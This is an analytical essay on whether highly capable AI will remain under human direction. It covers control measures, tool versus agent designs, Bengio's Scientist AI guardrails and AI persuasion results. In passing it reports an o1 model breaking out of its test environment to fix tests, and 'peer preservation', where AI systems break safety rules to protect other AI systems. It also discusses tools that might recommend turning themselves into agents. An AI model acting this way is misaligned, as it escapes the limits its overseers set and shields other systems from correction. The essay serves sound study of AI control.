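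### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Many arguments about superintelligence skip this distinction and move directly from very capable AI to AI that nobody can stop. They point out that modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors and owe their far greater power to tools and knowledge. AI adds to human power as long as people control it.

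They therefore want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They think people worried about superintelligence have largely given up on this and instead try to ensure that an arbitrarily powerful system would not act against human interests.

Most of their methods come from existing engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program has access only to the data and equipment its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a set threshold, monitors alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and designers can make its actions reversible. In the drug laboratory, an AI might run every experiment but be unable to exceed its budget or order a restricted chemical, and an unusual result could prompt a scientist to check.

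Proponents of this view would let AI decide many of its next steps, while people set its goals and limits and keep the power to stop it. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action would waste most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Factory work has already changed similarly. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, whereas people in factories now program robots, watch assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. People will also spend more time specifying tasks, because it is surprisingly hard to say exactly what you want, as anyone who has outsourced software knows. Firms will be tempted to remove these human steps and let AI do whole jobs, but Narayanan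 and Kapoor think the resulting errors will discourage them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that the market punishes poor control comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, leads the industry on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are public, and a regulator could take Cruise off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that consumers often can't judge safety, and that regulation had to correct market failures in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies raced to cut corners. The LessWrong critic adds that AI companies in a race have reason to tolerate errors, and that a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The case that AI will stay under human control is therefore much stronger where mistakes are visible, frequent and small than where they are hidden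 or rare.

### Limits that self-improvement would leave in place

Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about AI that builds better AI. He is a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that there are speed limits on its progress, and that control is enough without alignment. He was surprised that they had barely mentioned self-improvement.

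They answered in their guide that they had left out AI self-improvement because it wouldn't change their conclusion. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think the field is nowhere near such self-improvement and expect AI research to be automated gradually.

The words in brackets cover two kinds of limit. Suppose an AI redesigned itself every night for a month and became far better at medicine. A trial of its new drug would still have to run long enough for side effects to appear. But if a hospital refused to let the AI prescribe without a doctor because the AI made too many mistakes, a month of improvement might remove the reason for refusing. That limit is also external, but it lasts only as long as people choose to keep it, and self-improvement would give them less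 reason to keep the AI under human direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

### The executive who always agrees

Narayanan has himself described a future that tests what "human direction" means. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he suggested in his conversation with Cotra that chief executives might come to defer to AI on most or all big company decisions. The post gives the example of Tim Cook handing over most of the decisions at Apple.

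The post's objection is that such an AI would be AGI or very close to it, and might fall outside the definition only because people let it advise but not act. Permission doesn't matter under a definition based on ability, so the objection is sound if one system gives all the advice. A commenter replied that an executive could defer to many narrow systems instead. But their advice would sometimes conflict. If the pricing system recommended expanding and the finance system recommended cutting costs, somebody would have to decide between them. An executive who decided would still be directing the company, and an AI that could decide well across the whole business would no longer be narrow.

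Who is in charge depends on whether the executive can judge the AI's advice, as with the laboratory staff who receive an AI's proposals each morning. A record of constant agreement wouldn't show whether she can, but the board could find out by mixing a few deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and seeing whether she notices.

Even an executive who could judge the AI's advice might not stay in control for long. If its decisions were usually better than hers, she would usually lose money by overruling it, and competitors who always followed their AI's advice would do better. She would also gradually get less practice at making decisions herself. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect a human who must approve every action to become a rubber stamp.

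A company's directors can set its aims, inspect its accounts and dismiss the chief executive, but they usually leave daily decisions to her, and she is considered to run the company. If she always followed an AI's advice, the AI would be running the company and she would be in the board's position. She would keep control of the AI's goals and the power to stop it only if she could judge its results and manage without it. A goal such as "increase profits" would also leave the AI to choose nearly everything that employees and customers noticed.

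This case exposes a weakness in another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. The claim can be true even where the person contributes nothing. The LessWrong critic calls it roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. A person can always match an AI by copying its answer. The critic writes that human partners stopped adding anything to computer chess teams around 2013, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human in chess can hardly do better than defer to the computer.

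How much people would still direct AI depends on how many kinds of work are like chess, where AI far outperforms people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect very few. In many other areas, they think, people already perform about as well as the randomness of the world allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

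### Forecasting elections and wars

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The paper's reason is that much of the error in these forecasts is irreducible, meaning no forecaster could remove it with the information available.

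Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 60% chance, a forecaster who knows this and says 60% can expect a score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²), only 0.01 better than one who knows nothing and says 50%. But if careful reading would have revealed the outcome in advance, the best possible score was zero. How far AI could surpass human forecasters depends on the mix of these two kinds of question, which nobody knows.

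Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as possible. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misread them. They don't think biology fixes human ability, because people forecast better with better polling, training and tools, and AI itself may help them improve. They argue that enormous amounts of computation don't improve forecasting the way they improve chess, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost all the achievable accuracy.

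This answer clarifies their reasoning but makes the prediction harder to test. Humans limited to "simple automated tools" are clearly separate from the AI they are competing with, but if they can also use the best available AI, the contest is between an AI and people who can copy it.

The LessWrong critic thinks the prediction is close to failing and cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute. By this account, language models have overtaken the median forecaster from the general public. They still trail superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projects that the models will catch up by mid-2027.

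None of this contradicts the prediction yet. Members of the public aren't trained forecasters, and a model that matched superforecasters would not be outperforming them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, progress should slow as models approach the best humans, contrary to a straight-line projection. The most informative results will come after models catch up, when a large and growing lead over teams of superforecasters would refute the prediction and a long plateau at about their level would support it.

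The result could also fall in between. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become slightly better than humans at forecasting, but not far better, because much of what people want to forecast is chaotic. For example, a match between two top sports teams is close to a coin flip for any forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for "meaningfully", so both sides could claim that a small AI lead supports their view.

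A failure to beat humans at forecasting would also be weak evidence about other fields. The LessWrong critic points out that people reached only about 40% accuracy at predicting protein structures before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and that they weren't held back by speed. AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the claim that AI can far surpass humans in very few tasks, but a poor one to the claim that very capable AI stays under human direction, because it has great capability and almost no power.

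### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion so far. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

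In the first three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Human persuaders who were ordinary online workers could win £10, and the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below are percentage points.

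| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

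The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. Coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't reliably make them more persuasive. The last row uses only the AI's results from the second experiment. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information, whether or not it was true.

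In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

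These results refute the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, at least in text. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed matters in few real tasks, because writing speed appears to account for most of the difference. But the prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay made the same objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, so they didn't invent it in response to these results.

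Their prediction is therefore untested, though it looks less likely to be right than it did. They gave no separate reason for humans to be near the limit at harmful persuasion if they are well below it at other kinds. One possible reason is that people resist much harder when they have something to lose, and more facts may not overcome that resistance. To test this directly, researchers would have to try to persuade people to harm themselves, which no ethics committee should allow. They could instead use moderate stakes, such as trying to persuade people to choose the worse of two financial products.

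The LessWrong critic cites cases in which people died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These people suffered the gravest harm to their own interests, but without a comparison, the cases can't show whether an AI is more persuasive than a trained human.

### What would change their minds

No single breakthrough is supposed to count against the thesis, but other evidence could. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post, Narayanan told Cotra that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He and Kapoor also plan to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, to give early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think large effects require such capability but that it won't always be enough.

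In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long, that Google hadn't defined what counted as human intervention, and that outsiders couldn't check the work because Google hadn't released the code or the prompt. They also asked whether the agents had copied existing code, since simple operating systems are common student projects. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck and with little or no human help.

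This is a concession about scope. If people wrote most of that prompt, the project fits the expectation that human work will shift towards specification. Google's staff also directed the project. They chose what to build, and they added safeguards and started again when the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run.

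## The case for building capable AI without agency, and the argument that agents would replace it

Narayanan and Kapoor would let AI act and would use budgets, monitors and human supervisors to limit it. Other researchers want very capable AI that isn't an agent. They see agency as something developers add to a system and could leave out. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) take this view of today's products in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*. They describe planning modules, access to tools and memory that persists between sessions as design choices that shape whether a system only reacts or keeps pursuing a goal.

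The obvious objection is that competition would keep developers from continuing to leave agency out. If agents work faster and learn better, developers who build them will outcompete those who don't.

### A program that calculates and reports

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI in 2012 was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes Karnofsky at length and traces the idea to his discussions in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

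Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both begin by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity, such as the number of patients cured. An agent then performs the action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results of the action and the best alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to build the tool. Karnofsky thought they could be separated in nearly all existing software and expected the same of AGI. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, since neither step includes trying to get its advice accepted.

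In the drug laboratory, such a tool could plan the whole project, including which experiment to run next. It would do far more than an analysis tool, but the staff would decide whether to follow the plan.

Karnofsky was wrong about tools being the default. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI were all promoting agents in 2025. It also argues that developers may not always be able to separate calculation from action, because they train language models instead of writing them line by line, and training that rewards success can produce initiative nobody asked for. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding it for solving problems, so the example doesn't show that every training method would have this result.

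### Services with limited tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI systems could act but argued that no single agent would have to do everything. He imagined a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources and then delivering the result. Some services would develop new ones, so AI technology could improve very quickly and eventually do every task an AGI could, without any single system that improves itself or directs the rest.

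Some of Drexler's services are agents by the definition used here. A service that has to purify a protein might try one method, find that the yield is poor and switch to another. Drexler allows for such agents, but he claims that useful work doesn't require an agent with broad, lasting goals.

Whether the whole collection is an agent depends on how people connect the services. If scientists read each result and choose the next service, they direct the work. If the laboratory adds a coordinator, a service that reads the results and assigns the next task, the coordinator and the services under it form an agent with wide scope, even though every other part stops when its task ends. Drexler could limit the coordinator too, perhaps to one drug, one budget and one year. But a laboratory with a good coordinator would save money by giving it a second drug and a longer deadline.

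Drexler also wrote before companies had language models that could do thousands of different tasks. The same model can now design an experiment, write the robot's code and review the result. If one model provides all three services, the limits on each come from permissions and instructions, because any of them could do the others' work.

### How Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues make a more technical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear from loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

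It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and predict the data well. A neural network called the inference machine then answers questions by approximating a weighted average over the theories.

Suppose a theory with a weight of 70% implies that a new drug has a 1% chance of damaging the liver, and a rival theory with a weight of 30% implies a 60% chance. The weighted average is about 19% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60%). A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1% and might let a dangerous trial go ahead.

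Training an AI on human writing makes it harder to keep goals out of the system. People write to persuade, flatter and protect themselves, and a system that learns to continue their sentences may learn to do the same. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes converting most texts into records of who claimed what, a step it calls contextualisation. "Red wine prevents heart disease" would become "this author wrote that red wine prevents heart disease", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

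They would also train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. Developers couldn't even choose which version to keep using by how accurate its forecasts had been, since a predictor can improve its score by making the world easier to predict. Today's chatbots learn partly from whether people like their answers, which this rule forbids.

Before the system released an answer, a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The guardrail would withhold the answer if the increase reached a set threshold.

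Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that such training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. They group predictors by how far their answers are from the probabilities the data justify. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

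They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would occur only if the predictor misjudged 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But one predictor's mistakes are rarely independent. If it wrongly classified flattery as harmless, it could approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say their proof doesn't assume independence, but they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. The proof shows what researchers would have to establish, which they haven't yet done.

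### What LawZero has built so far

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, including Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

By late 2026 LawZero had published mostly theory. Its research page lists papers but no released system. One paper reports an experiment in which existing open models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but the experiment didn't test the new design. The 2026 safety paper states what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

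The plans now involve more action by the AI. The safety paper puts any agency the system needs into a "scaffold", code around the predictor that people can inspect. *AI Safety* describes a scaffold that receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research, although the safety argument doesn't cover them.

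A complete system of this kind could plan, act and revise its plan, which would make it an agent by the definition used here. Unlike the goals of today's agents, its goals would be in code that people could read, and the predictor would not favor any outcome. Bengio's team is therefore trying to ensure that an AI's goals come only from people, rather than to keep AI from acting at all.

### Leaving out one of three properties

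In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that nobody build a system that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still combine two of them. A self-driving car could be autonomous and skilled because it only drives, and a chatbot could be general and intelligent if it waited for instructions. Aguirre would enforce this with limits on computing power and with the strictest legal liability for systems that combine all three.

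Autonomy is easier to add back than generality or intelligence. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. This might take only a short program, while making a narrow system general usually means training a new one. A ban on autonomy alone would be hard to enforce once a general and intelligent system was widely available, so Aguirre's plan depends heavily on its limits on computing power.

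### Why agents might win

Branwen expects agents to replace tools partly because people want results more than advice. Drivers want to arrive, and investors want profit rather than a tip about which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading firm's decisions, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast, however good its software becomes. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents but thinks the pressure to use them will always exist.

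Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next, which helps it learn. For example, a clinical trial that stops as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. An agent can also refrain from acting and do only what a tool would do. So given enough data to learn when to act, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

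### When human approval is worth the wait

The economic argument for agents is strongest where decisions are fast and individual errors cost little. It also gets stronger as the AI makes fewer errors, because human review then saves less. Suppose a drug laboratory's AI proposes experiments that cost $50,000 each. One proposal in 50 is useless, and a scientist reviewing them catches half of those. Each review then saves $500 on average (50,000 × 1/50 × 1/2). If a review costs $200 in salary and delay, it is worth keeping. But if the AI improves until only one proposal in 500 is useless, a review saves $50 on average, so the laboratory would save money by dropping it.

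More expensive errors change the result. If a bad proposal could injure patients and cost $5 million, a review would save $5,000 even at the lower error rate. In biology the delay is also often short compared with the experiment. Human approval can therefore pay for itself even when the AI is very good, as long as the reviewer can still recognise a bad proposal.

Branwen doubts that reviewers who mostly follow a machine's advice will stay competent, and thinks they can even do harm. A reviewer who rejects good proposals more often than bad ones makes the system worse. When people partnered with computers in chess, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

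Firms may not return decisions to people even after expensive errors. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour when its software malfunctioned. Branwen argues that no high-frequency trading firm could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable. Such a firm can test its software better or limit its losses automatically, but it can't have someone approve each trade.

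Scientist AI offers a way around this because it could do the reviewing instead of a person. Bengio and colleagues want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. People would set the threshold, and the check could be fast. But Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Branwen is right that agents become more intelligent than systems without agency, the guardrail would fail with the most capable agents.

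### Can AI learn as well without acting?

Branwen's argument about intelligence covers choices with very different risks. An AI that orders a virus for an experiment changes something outside the computer, while one that decides which part of an image to examine more closely does not.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can design experiments from probabilities alone. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A has a 90% chance of success if one theory is true and 10% if the other is, while for experiment B the chances are 55% and 45%. On average, A provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true, and B about 0.007. The AI can therefore select A by calculation, without preferring either theory.

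In the 2026 design, the scaffold could also search databases and use tools. Any trained component that chose between tools would have to be trained to improve the estimate, not to change the world. So a system can choose its own data and computations without goals in the world, which removes much of Branwen's argument.

It is less clear whether an AI could become an excellent researcher without learning from the results of its own actions. A good scientist knows which ideas are worth a year's work, and may have learned this from projects that failed. Bengio's team could train its predictor on records of other people's projects, but scientists publish their failures less often than their successes. The team could not reward the predictor for running successful projects of its own, because that would train it to pursue particular outcomes. If such practice turns out to be essential, Scientist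 AI will fall behind agents that can learn this way.

Branwen's comparison of the best agent with the best tool doesn't settle whether agents would replace tools. Even if the best possible agent is at least as good, developers have to choose between systems they can train and trust. Bengio's team has proved accuracy only in the limit of unlimited computing power. In 2025 it acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems with short theories.

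### Is advice safer than action?

*Tools want to become agents*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could recommend may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has the same effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

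One reader objected in the comments that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop wouldn't create an agent that kept going. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, but carrying out the plan could still create such an agent.

Armstrong's argument only works if the plans a tool can propose include using the tool itself. Google Maps chooses only among routes, so it can't propose taking over the car. An AGI planning a cure for a disease would consider who should run the laboratory, and recommending itself might be honest and correct. The owner could refuse, but progress would be slower, which is Branwen's economic argument again.

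A disguised plan would be more dangerous, but to produce one the tool would have to choose its wording to win acceptance. Karnofsky's tool is not instructed to do that, and Drexler argued that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to persuade. But if developers reward a tool whenever people approve of its advice, they teach it to win approval, whatever its instructions are. Armstrong's worry therefore applies much more to a tool trained this way than to one trained as Bengio proposes.

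Even an honest forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a trusted AI forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a forecast that the bank would survive might also come true. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for a forecast in an imagined world where the AI's answer has no effect. In the 2026 design, the scaffold would choose between self-fulfilling forecasts using criteria that people could inspect, such as which one carries the lower risk of harm. The forecast given to customers would therefore help determine whether the bank failed.

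One advantage of advice is that people can refuse it. How much safety this adds depends on how easily they can check a plan before following it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof even if nobody trusts the system that wrote it. But no scientist can tell from reading a treatment plan whether the drug will cause cancer in ten years. Armstrong has also pointed out that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people.

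### A contest between agents and predictors

If a non-agentic system matched agents on open-ended research at a similar cost, Branwen's case would be much weaker. Once a capable Scientist AI exists, researchers could test this by giving three teams the same unsolved problems, computing power and laboratory budget. One team would use an agent that had learned from the results of its own actions. A second would use a Scientist AI predictor with a scaffold that chose and ran the experiments. The third would use the same predictor but have scientists approve every experiment. Independent judges would compare the number of confirmed findings, the time taken and the serious errors.

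If the agent clearly beat the scaffolded predictor, that would support Branwen's claim that learning through action makes AI more intelligent. If the predictor did much better with a scaffold than with scientists approving each step, human approval would reduce performance as much as Branwen expects. If all three teams did about equally well, companies would have much less reason to train AI on the consequences of its actions. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments would also agree on limits more easily if safer systems could provide many of the same benefits.

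The contest would provide little evidence about rare disasters, which need a separate test. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching those with similar accuracy for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

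## How much faster work goes when AI does one step, and when it does them all

Branwen expects competition to favour agents partly because they save time. The time saved depends on how much of the work the AI takes over and how fast the rest can go. A short calculation gives the saving for a single laboratory project, and economists use a more general version to forecast growth.

### The speed of one project

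Suppose a project in the drug laboratory takes 100 days, and staff spend 15 of them analysing data. (All the laboratory figures in this section are illustrative.) If an AI did the analysis instantly, the project would take 85 days and run 1.18 times as fast.

In general, suppose a step takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast. It then takes s/k of the original time, while everything else still takes 1 − s. The project speeds up by a factor of

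1 / (1 − s + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if much of it has to run in sequence. Even if k is infinite, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − s).

Now suppose the AI does all the thinking. It forms the hypotheses, designs the experiments, analyses the results and decides what to try next. This took staff 60 days. The AI is 20 times as fast, so it takes 3. The physical work still takes 40 days, so the whole project takes 43 days instead of 100, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only 2.5 times as fast.

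To run ten times as fast, the project would have to take 10 days. Thinking takes 3 of them, so the physical work would have to shrink almost sixfold, from 40 days to 7. Faster thinking alone can't do this. The AI would have to redesign the experiments, perhaps by finding a quicker way to measure a drug's effect, or by learning enough from each round to skip some later ones.

Human direction also limits the speedup. Suppose a scientist has to approve ten decisions during the project, and each approval takes a day. The 43-day project then takes 53 days, which is still 1.9 times as fast as the original. But if the AI had cut the project to 10 days, the approvals would double its length and reduce the speedup from tenfold to fivefold. Waiting for approval therefore takes away more of the speedup as the AI does the experiments faster.

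Amdahl's law describes how much faster one project goes, but the number of projects a laboratory completes can grow by a very different factor. Suppose the 40 days of physical work consist of 10 days at the bench and 30 days of waiting for cells to grow. Each project used to take 70 days of staff time and now takes only the 10 at the bench. With enough incubators and equipment, the same staff could complete seven times as many projects a year, though each would still take 43 days. Amodei's tenfold forecast relies partly on such parallel work, but patients waiting for one particular drug would benefit only from the 2.3-fold speedup.

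### When one step can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each step. In practice, a laboratory can sometimes use more of a cheap step to save on an expensive one. If computation costs almost nothing, for example, it can simulate a thousand molecules and test only the best ten. Economists allow for this with a constant-elasticity formula. If a step with share s becomes k times as productive, output rises by a factor of

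(s·k^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) describes how easily the steps replace one another. It is 1 when they are perfect substitutes and negative when they are hard to substitute. If ρ is −1, then k^ρ is 1/k and the outer exponent is also −1, so the formula becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k), which is Amdahl's law.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows the gain from improving thinking, which makes up 60% of the project.

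| σ | ρ | Gain if thinking is 20 times as productive | Gain if thinking is infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | −1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 0 (the formula approaches k^s) | 6.0 | No limit |

An infinitely productive AI is hardly better than one that is 20 times as productive as people if σ is 0.3, but almost four times as good if σ is 0.75. So two forecasters who agree completely about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether superintelligence would change much.

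The value of s is small for an analysis tool and large for an AI that does all the thinking. An AI that also found ways to replace bench work with computation would in effect raise σ. Forecasters usually take σ from historical data, so they assume AI won't change it much.

### AI as a saving on existing tasks

The best-known low forecast comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For small changes, the constant-elasticity formula gives nearly the same answer whatever ρ is, so he doesn't have to determine how easily tasks can replace one another.

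*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate: about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. If AI cut the cost of these tasks by an illustrative 15%, productivity would rise by about 0.7% in total (0.046 × 0.15). Acemoglu's own result is similar. He expects productivity to rise by roughly 0.05% a year and GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6% higher after ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

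In this calculation AI is a tool in the sense that its scope is narrow. It makes some existing tasks cheaper, while people do everything else as before. Neither input accounts for an AI that invents a new method or runs a research programme. "Contra Acemoglu on AI" objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The inputs are also dated. The 20% comes from a 2023 study, and the 23% from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what companies can now do with language models.

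Acemoglu kept his method in the published version, but other economists have changed the inputs. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, against less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses his formula, but updates the evidence on which tasks AI can do and how much businesses save. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The low forecast therefore depends heavily on the inputs, although even Aghion and Bunel's higher estimate is far below the forecasts of economists who model AI taking over most work.

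### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which AI can automate tasks in research and in the production of goods. They gave conditions for different outcomes rather than a growth forecast. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, tasks that AI can't do may hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. An AI limited to analysing data would automate one research task and leave the rest as bottlenecks.

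Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford have since tried to quantify this. They call the tasks "weak links" because all are essential and the scarcest limits output. If tasks that make up a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of GDP, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%.

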